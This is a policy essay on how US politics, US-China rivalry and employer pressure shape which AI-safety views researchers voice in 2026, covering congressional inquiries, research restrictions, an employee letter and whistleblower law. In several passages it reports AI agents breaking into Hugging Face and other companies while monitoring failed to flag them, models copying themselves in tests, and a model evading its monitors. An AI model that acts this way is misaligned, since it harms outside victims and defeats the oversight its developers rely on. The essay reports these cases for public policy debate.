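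Concern about loss of control has therefore received some support from both parties, though Casar and his colleagues asked for regulation, not a pause. Congress has been more suspicious of people who want to stop data centres from being built and, since Cotton's letter, of people who appear beside Chinese scientists.

### Costs without a finding of wrongdoing

The Stanford Internet Observatory was a research group that studied false information online. During the 2020 election it worked with other researchers to track false claims about voting and report some posts to social media companies. In 2023 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, requested documents from Stanford University and then subpoenaed them. Private plaintiffs also sued the researchers.

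The observatory lost its leading staff, and in June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that it was being wound down after Stanford spent millions of dollars on legal costs. Stanford denied dismantling the group and said some of its work would continue. It also said the observatory's founding grants were running out, so the inquiry may not have been the only cause. But the university complained that lawsuits and congressional investigations were chilling research.

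Jordan's committee believed it was defending free speech. Its staff concluded in a November 2023 report that the researchers had helped the government get social media companies to remove lawful posts, including true statements and jokes. Jordan greeted the news about the observatory with "Free speech wins again!" The Supreme Court never decided whether the government had coerced the companies, because it ruled in June 2024 that the plaintiffs in a case on the subject lacked standing to sue. No court found that the Stanford researchers had broken the law.

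AI safety groups are in a different position, since most of them do not ask companies to remove people's posts. But Cruz told RAND that the people shaping AI regulation were the same ones who had helped censor social media.

An inquiry takes time and money to answer, whether or not it finds anything. Suppose a subpoena costs $300,000 to answer, and the safety group that receives it has ten staff and a budget of $2 million. The group would lose 15% of its budget, enough to pay one or two researchers, and might also have to tell donors that their names could become public. Stanford could absorb a bill ten times larger. The group's director might decide to drop the subject that attracted the subpoena. Similarly, half the health researchers in Kempner's survey changed the wording of their applications, although none of them had lost a grant.

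## US-China comparisons: how competition changes what can be said and with whom

Senator Cotton's complaint about a panel with two Chinese speakers makes most sense to someone who already believes that the United States and China are racing to build AI. American officials have used that belief to oppose regulation and restrict joint research. China also restricts its own scientists, so American and Chinese researchers who want to write a safety paper together may face obstacles from both governments.

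### The race argument

The argument's premises are that a country's security depends on leading in AI and that delay helps China catch up. If both are true, people who call for delay are helping China, whether they mean to or not.

Official US policy holds that technological leadership brings security. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan's website, *AI Action Plan*, claims that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead.

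Some people who warn about AI's dangers also make this argument. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies being the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is about as capable as people at most intellectual work. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

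Leading in AI could plausibly protect a country from hacking, since a country whose models find software flaws first can repair its own systems before a rival attacks them. But a lead doesn't protect a country from its own models, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. A country could also win the race and be less secure than before if *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) is right that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict.

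Officials usually argue against delay by complaining about regulation. Vice President JD Vance said that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*. Companies explicitly link the argument to China. OpenAI, for example, has argued that copyright rules would hurt America's chances in the AI race.

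How much a pause would help China depends on what Chinese developers do meanwhile. If the American lead is *L* months, the pause lasts *P* months, and Chinese developers continue at a fraction *r* of their usual speed, the remaining lead is

*L* − *r* × *P*

In July, CAISI estimated that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about six months behind American models in general ability. A three-month American pause would cut that lead to three months if Chinese developers kept working at full speed, or to four and a half months if they slowed by half. A year-long pause would eliminate the lead in either case.

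Chinese developers might well slow down if American developers paused, judging by evidence from the people who take the threat from China most seriously. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on China published an investigation, listed on its website, of what it calls China's campaign to acquire frontier AI by legal and illegal means. The more Chinese developers depend on American advances, the less they would gain from an American pause, because there would be fewer advances to acquire. If both countries paused, *r* would be zero and the lead would stay at six months. The 2023 open letter was addressed to all AI laboratories, not only American ones.

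Critics also doubt that China is racing. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). According to a longer version of this argument, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, the real contest is mostly between American companies, and many promoters of race talk stand to benefit from it. Their interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

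The doubt that China is seeking global dominance looks weaker than it did in 2025, since Chinese companies have released models only months behind the American leaders. But companies can follow closely for commercial reasons even if their government has no such aim. The idea of a race may also be self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold. A group of British experts raised the same worry in essays described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, and added that talk of a race narrows political choices.

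"Calls for delay help China" can mean that a pause would benefit China, which people can dispute with evidence like CAISI's. It can also suggest that the person calling for a pause is serving China, which is an accusation of disloyalty. Oppenheimer could answer arguments about the Soviet Union in 1949, but he found it much harder to defend himself in 1954, when officials questioned whether he could be trusted.

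### American limits on research with China

One of the older restrictions, the Wolf Amendment, prohibits NASA from funding bilateral research with China unless Congress and the FBI specifically authorise it, according to the Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security* (2026). In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, who later opened the inquiry into OpenAI, proposed a bill to bar Americans from helping to advance AI in China, but it did not pass that year.

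A 2025 bill from Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, would have denied Defense Department money to projects done with researchers from Chinese organisations that the US government considers security risks. Scientists strongly opposed it. The House passed the bill, but the annual defence policy law did not include it, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

The Select Committee on China, which Moolenaar chairs, had made its case that September in *Fox in the Henhouse*. The report counted about 1,400 papers in two years that acknowledged Pentagon money and had Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations connected to China's defence research and industry, according to The Independent's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* (2025). The full value of the grants behind the papers was over $2.5 billion, but that figure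 does not show how much paid for joint work. In July 2026, however, Moolenaar said the same report had identified about 2,400 publications (Select Committee on China, *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*).

The committee argues that scientific openness depends on mutual trust, and that Chinese institutions serve the state's military and economic aims. Some Pentagon officials had defended leaving research open if it was "neither controlled nor classified", which is close to the rule Reagan set in 1985. They disagree over whether the government should restrict research because of who the partner is, even when nothing in the paper is secret.

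Moolenaar has since won part of what he wanted without a new law. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a policy that stops senior researchers on its grants from holding posts at restricted organisations, taking research support from them or working with them on NSF-funded projects, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar*. His proposed Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act would apply the same standard to every federal agency. In March 2026 he had also demanded that the NSF pause funding for the University of Washington and Texas A&M because researchers at both had worked with people affiliated with the Chinese military. The two universities were being paid to help run the NSF's research-security programme, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Demands the National Science Foundation Suspend Award Funding* (2026).

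In October the committee published *How to Stop China's Theft of America's Taxpayer-Funded Research* with more than 700 pages of previously unpublished investigative files. The Tribune's *US House Committee urges passage of SIRA Act* reports that the files describe allegedly undisclosed jobs at Chinese institutions, payments from them and repeated failures to report such ties. Some of the problems lasted for years and involved several grants. The committee argues that these cannot all be paperwork errors, which seems fair. Releasing the files lets outsiders check its evidence.

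But the release could also frighten people who have done nothing wrong. Many of the scientists in Xie and colleagues' survey already feared liability for mistakes on forms, and they could now also fear that a congressional committee will publish their files. AASF, the scholars' group that helped distribute the survey, has called for clear rules and due process, "not unjust suspicion". At a hearing in July, the committee's Democrats complained that the administration's budget cuts and policies were scaring away talent (*Transcript of Ranking Member Khanna’s Opening Statement*, 2026).

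### The NeurIPS dispute

NeurIPS is one of the main conferences for machine-learning research, including AI safety. In March 2026 the American foundation that runs it stopped accepting papers from organisations under US sanctions. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference* names the technology companies Huawei and SMIC among those affected.

Senior Chinese researchers resigned in protest after NeurIPS tightened its sanctions compliance, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced a boycott. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the organisers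 apologised and changed course, though it mistakes NeurIPS for a neuroscience conference.

The apology did not end the boycott. CAST still refused to count papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 when it assessed scientists' work, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). A researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that he was unsure whether to submit a paper. His collaborators came from several regions, institutions and companies, each with its own constraints. He asked to remain anonymous so he could speak freely about where to send the paper.

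The conference rule and the boycott applied regardless of what a paper argued. They would have hurt a Chinese engineer who thought AI was perfectly safe as much as one who wanted to halt it. But the dispute made it harder for researchers from the two countries to meet, and supporters of cooperation need those meetings more than opponents do.

### Chinese limits, and what Chinese researchers publish

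By 2025, Reuters had reported that China was telling its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns (cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). Advice like this is hard to study because the government need not publish it. If a Chinese scientist declines an invitation to a workshop in California, the organisers may never know whether he was busy, had visa trouble or was told not to go.

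China also tightened its state-secrets law in 2024. The revised law covers "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if leaked. It also restricts people's foreign travel for a period after they leave jobs with access to state secrets. A scientist at a state institution may struggle to tell whether a failed safety test is a work secret, and the safest choice is to say nothing about it.

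Chinese scientists nevertheless publish research on loss of control. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models could make working copies of themselves when told to. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The team was able to publish this finding even though it made a leading Chinese product look worse than an American one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) also notes that several leading Chinese developers signed voluntary safety commitments issued by a think tank under a government ministry.

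Chinese researchers have much less freedom to write about harm caused by their own government. A study of bias in hiring software is probably safe to publish, but a study of how police use AI to track Uyghurs would endanger its author. Research on a model that copies itself is easier to permit because it does not implicate any official.

### Which safety research rivals can share

Governments have some good reasons to worry about joint safety research with a rival country. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks: the work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than the home country, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

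Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model is a good candidate for cooperation. Two countries that agreed to limit large training runs would need a way to do this. The developer already knows the number, so confirming it is unlikely to improve anyone's model. Each country would also trust the method more if it had helped design it. Either country might build in a way to cheat, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

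Methods for finding out the worst a model can do are riskier to share. Testers use *elicitation techniques* to draw out a model's full abilities, and these can also improve the model. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some systems. A country that shared an unpublished technique like this would be helping its rival make its models more capable.

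| Area | Safer to share | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check the computing power used in training | Security arrangements at an inspected data centre |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Detailed practices for national-security uses |
| Infrastructure | General software for running tests | Details of national computing systems |
| Evaluation | Tests for false or biased content | Elicitation techniques, or weak points in a country's networks |

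Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluation. They base this on judgement rather than measurement, and they do not weigh the benefits of each area. One of the paper's two lead authors works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, so he has a professional interest in cooperation. But the researchers openly acknowledge what could go wrong, and the United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

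If governments restricted contact only where dangerous detail could leak, researchers who test models for hacking ability would face the tightest limits. Moolenaar's approach instead restricts contact by institution. Under the SIRA Act, a federally funded American could not work with a listed Chinese university on either hacking or measuring computing power. The committee would reply that an institution tied to China's military can exploit any contact. For supporters of cooperation, though, restricting by institution means losing joint projects that carry little technical risk.

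### Scientists' dialogues and official talks

American and Chinese scientists have continued to work together and issue joint statements. Bucknall and colleagues report that China became the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers in 2017 and remained so, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Their figures exclude 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they cannot show whether recent tensions have reduced this work.

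The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several "red lines", including one that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. The Fudan team tested for this kind of copying later that year. At another meeting, in Venice, participants recommended joint research on verification.

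These scientists signed statements supporting cooperation and, in some cases, expressing a shared fear of losing control of AI. Both views can clearly still be expressed despite competition. But most of the signatories are eminent enough to survive some suspicion, while a young researcher who depends on a visa or a federal grant has much more to lose.

Official talks have gone less smoothly. Presidents Biden and Xi discussed AI in California in 2023, and their governments sent delegations to Geneva the next year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side treated American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".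 Many American officials suspect China of the same thing. Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in spring 2026. In May, Aalok Mehta, who runs a think-tank programme on AI, still saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal discussions with China about governing AI. Four months later, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that they planned another high-level exchange by November.

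The US and China have agreed on little. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to disclose.

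Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue at a gala in New York on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. A week later, the next talks had not yet been held, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

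Bessent's plan for talks with Beijing contrasts with American secrecy at home, where the White House had still not published its own framework for testing models. Depending on what the two sides exchange, Chinese officials could learn something about how the United States tests frontier models before American academics do. The plan also shows how much the acceptability of contact with China depends on who makes it. Five months after Cotton's letter, a cabinet member was promoting talks with Beijing on much the same subject as the panel Cotton had objected to.

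### How competition affects each safety view

Competition most directly burdens the view that the US and China should cooperate, because both countries restrict the contact it recommends. Support for official crisis talks has become more respectable since spring 2026, but independent joint research has become riskier.

Rules that keep American and Chinese researchers apart make it harder to argue for a pause in AI development by both countries. Such a pause depends on cooperation, because each country would need to check that the other had stopped, using methods that both trusted. The rules make those methods harder to develop, and sceptics can then point to their absence as a reason not to pause. People who want to slow development can still legally say so. Having to answer "what about China?" is ordinary debate, and it is a good question for anyone who wants the United States to pause alone.

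Competition helps people who warn about misuse when the attacker they fear is China, because CAISI's reports on Chinese models and congressional investigations keep the subject in the news. But it can work against those who also want stricter rules at home, since a mandatory test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would delay American companies too.

The US-China talks do little to open discussion of AI's harms to groups or society. Bessent's description of the talks did not mention discrimination or surveillance, and neither government much wants to hear the other's criticism on those subjects.

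Fear of losing control of AI has remained easier to discuss than the race argument would suggest. Triolo thinks one likely reason to use the warning channel is an AI agent breaking into computers without authorisation, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The two governments may find such accidents easier to discuss than deliberate attacks, because neither has to accuse the other of causing them.

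## Which safety views AI researchers voice in public, and who voices them

In 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies publicly warned that people could lose control of AI, and some of them called for slowing its development. Treating AI safety research as a national-security matter has therefore not silenced these two views in general. But nearly all the dissenters on record work for private companies, and nobody has a comparable record for people who work for the government or hold government security clearances.

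### The employee letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They feared that automated AI research could make AI improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that research. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. The programmer and blogger Willison reports that the count later passed 1,300.

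Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so signing it took little courage at either company. The signatures are better evidence about whether researchers fear the government, because the Trump administration had argued that international rules on AI would hold the United States back against China. Meta's chief scientist also signed, though The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that day that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

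The open letter from frontier lab employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi supports the letter and thinks its drafters deliberately wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and left the full danger unstated, so that more people could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the drafters of toning down their message. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

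Nolan suggests that the drafters may also have been adapting to the political climate, which would be a mild form of self-censorship. A simpler explanation comes from Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signers. He told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

Signers could go further in public comments, and 70 people left one. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". The comments include all five safety views. A Google engineer wanted to work with China on safety, a Meta vice president described the risk of large-scale cyberattacks, and a Meta project manager listed discrimination and privacy violations alongside loss of control. A roboticist at OpenAI signed but wanted the United States to keep its lead.

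### Who signed anonymously

Signers could hide their names, and about 24% did. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a copy of the signer list made on the day of publication, and it can be used to compare employers.

| Employer | Signers | Anonymous (approximate) | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |

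Google's signers hid their names twice as often as OpenAI's. Fear of the US government alone would not explain this difference, since all four companies operate under that government. The employers' attitudes might explain it, since The Next Web reports official endorsements only from Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta doesn't fit this explanation, but its chief executive dislikes such letters, so the most nervous people there may not have signed at all.

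The government had treated Anthropic more harshly than any other American developer, yet Anthropic's staff were the most likely to sign. thezvi quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These figures don't show that Anthropic's staff are braver, because the company attracts people who already worry about AI. thezvi noticed that one developer, xAI, was conspicuously missing.

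In an earlier letter, from June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked for a right to warn the public, and six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The letter from two years later had far more signers, and the anonymous share was about half as large, even though the government had become much more involved in AI security. The comparison is rough because the 2024 signers were criticising their employers, which is riskier than signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed.

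### A resignation, a reply and a joint paper

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work (the effort to make AI do what people intend), agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He considered the risk from present models low.

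Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that Coxon also claimed many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is direct testimony that people understate their concern about loss of control, but Coxon attributes the understatement to a wish to seem reasonable and does not mention clearances, contracts or officials. He is also only one witness, and he was trying to persuade his former colleagues.

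Others suspect the companies of exaggerating. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. That seems unlikely in Hubinger's case, because telling investors that the company has no plan for its most dangerous product would probably deter them. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts.

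Sources told Semafor that the resignation was a large part of the motivation for a bipartisan AI safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Ted Cruz, one of the senators negotiating the bill, had accused the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2024 of failing to register as a foreign agent.

On 28 September, researchers at that centre, usually called GovAI, published a paper warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. Their co-authors included Yoshua Bengio; Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern machine learning; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. The next day the lead author, Alan Chan, told reporters in Washington that "we can't trust them completely", referring to AI companies' reports on the safety of their own models. Cruz had criticised both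 GovAI and Bengio by name, which evidently did not stop either from arguing about AI policy in the United States, though it may have deterred smaller groups.

### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic also published findings that made them look bad. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test in which its models attacked Hugging Face, and its later report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what they were doing. Anthropic said its models were running without the safety monitoring used on public versions when they broke into three companies. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports both admissions. They are among the best public evidence for people who fear loss of control, and no security agency stopped their publication.

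OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret, though, because Hugging Face had detected it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. When a model misbehaves without harming an outsider, there is no outside victim to report it. OpenAI has since encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. That was a sensible precaution, but outsiders now have to rely largely on OpenAI to explain why the model attacked.

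### Who is missing

| Group | What they have said in public | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | More than 1,100 signed the July letter | How many agreed with it but were afraid to sign |
| Academics | Hinton and Bengio co-wrote the September paper | Whether those with federal grants say less |
| Government scientists | Some former officials have spoken, often anonymously | What serving staff would say if they could |
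| Cleared contractors | No comparable letter | How many have withheld an opinion |
| Foreign nationals | At least one signer described himself as one | How many others signed, and how many avoided it |

Only employees of AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, so the absence of officials and professors from the list is not evidence of their views. The Institute for Security and Technology's confidential survey, the closest thing to data on officials, suggests that many people in government circles fear losing control of AI, but no public list shows how many would say so under their own names. CAISI's silence about American models makes its scientists' views even harder to guess.

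Silence from contractors with security clearances would be the most informative, because both their employers and prepublication review can restrict what they say. Nobody has counted these contractors. The July list includes an Anthropic salesperson who handles public-sector customers and signed by name, so depending on government business does not always keep people quiet. However, selling to an agency does not necessarily involve access to its classified information.

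Signatory lists don't record nationality, but Christian Ryan of Anthropic wrote in his comment that, "as a foreign national", he saw a US-supported effort as existential for the free world. A month earlier, a government directive had barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two of the company's models. Ryan's comment shows that a foreign employee could support the letter openly, though he was praising American leadership, and a Chinese colleague might not have felt safe recommending joint research with Beijing.

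### Commercial reasons for silence

Companies were restricting what their staff could say before the government took much interest. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Kokotajlo then signed a June 2024 letter whose signatories complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

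Dismissals are harder to fix than bad contracts because the reason for a dismissal is easy to dispute. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product and raising concerns about children. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Her colleagues cannot tell who is right and may decide not to raise concerns themselves. No security agency was involved in either case.

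Companies also publish less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed results in 2022 on how a model's abilities grow with computing power and data. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues report that much of the best information now stays inside the companies. Companies can justify this as protecting trade secrets or America's lead over China. Fist and colleagues think both concerns are manageable, since leading developers in the US and China probably already know most of the general technical facts.

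Fear of losing government business is both a commercial and a security pressure. For example, after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, managers at another developer could have told staff to stop criticising military uses of AI. Staff would have experienced this as an order from their employer, even though the government's action would have led to it.

Developers also need officials' goodwill to release their models. Nolan reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials thought its capabilities resembled those that had led to the June restrictions on Anthropic. OpenAI had much better relations with the Pentagon than Anthropic did, so this is evidence that officials were responding to what the models could do, not punishing Anthropic for its opinions. The delay also gives every developer a reason to avoid annoying officials.

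### How to tell the two pressures apart

The best test would compare people who share an employer but not a clearance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 800 researchers without clearances and 200 with them, all bound by the same confidentiality agreement. In an anonymous survey, 30% of each group favour slowing AI development. In public, 80 of the uncleared researchers (10%) say so, but only 8 of the cleared ones (4%) do. Among people who hold the view, the share who voice it is

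10 / 30 ≈ 33% without a clearance, and 4 / 30 ≈ 13% with one.

The shared agreement cannot explain that gap, so the clearance or the classified work probably does. Without the survey, the gap might only mean that people who favour a slowdown avoid classified work. The comparison should also cover the misuse view, to check whether the clearance discourages some views more than others or makes people equally cautious about everything.

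The views people avoid voicing also help distinguish commercial pressure from security pressure. Commercial pressure should mostly discourage criticism of the employer and its products, while security pressure should discourage criticism of the government and sympathy for cooperation with China. In the comments on the July letter, a Google employee worried that his company was contributing to a dangerous race, but criticism of the Trump administration is hard to find. That fits security pressure slightly better, although people asking a government for help have reason to be polite to it anyway.

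The timing of researchers' silence would also help show its cause. It would suggest the government was the cause if the silence began with the Pentagon's measures of February 2026, or lawyers worried about investors if it began just before a share sale. A law against corporate retaliation would be an even clearer test, because it would reduce the commercial risk of speaking without changing government secrecy.

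### Legal protection for insiders

Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues explain that these laws were little use to the signers of the 2024 letter, because the dangers the signers feared were not yet illegal.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It forbids large AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it protects only reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company. Hubinger probably has such a job and Coxon probably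 did not, but the law protected neither man's post on X, so Hubinger had to rely mostly on Anthropic's tolerance.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation. They could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not act, sue in federal court for reinstatement and double back pay. congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that companies could not make staff sign these rights away, which would address agreements like OpenAI's in 2024.

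The bill would protect some warnings better than others. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill covers security lapses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The first category would cover an engineer who finds that hackers could copy her company's model. A researcher who thinks current models are fairly safe but fears later ones, as Hubinger does, has no lapse or specific danger to report yet. Neither law does much to protect someone who only believes that her employer should stop.

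Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November and had probably not become law by the start of December. If Congress does not pass it before the new session in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Grassley will no longer be in the majority, but the bill also has Democratic co-sponsors.

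Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would also protect whistleblowers. Baker Botts warns in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the bill would override some state laws on disclosing risks and reporting incidents. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Officials would learn more, but findings that companies now keep secret could become government secrets.

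People whose evidence is classified are in the weakest position. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants, but it does not protect them if they give classified information to the press or the public. Separate rules let staff and contractors at intelligence agencies such as the NSA take a classified concern to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. An agency may not lawfully revoke someone's clearance in retaliation for such a report. If it does, under *Egan* that person has to appeal mainly within the executive branch.

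A contractor who has seen a model evade its monitors in a classified test can warn an inspector general, but she cannot show the result to Hubinger or anyone else arguing in public about whether AI companies should slow down.
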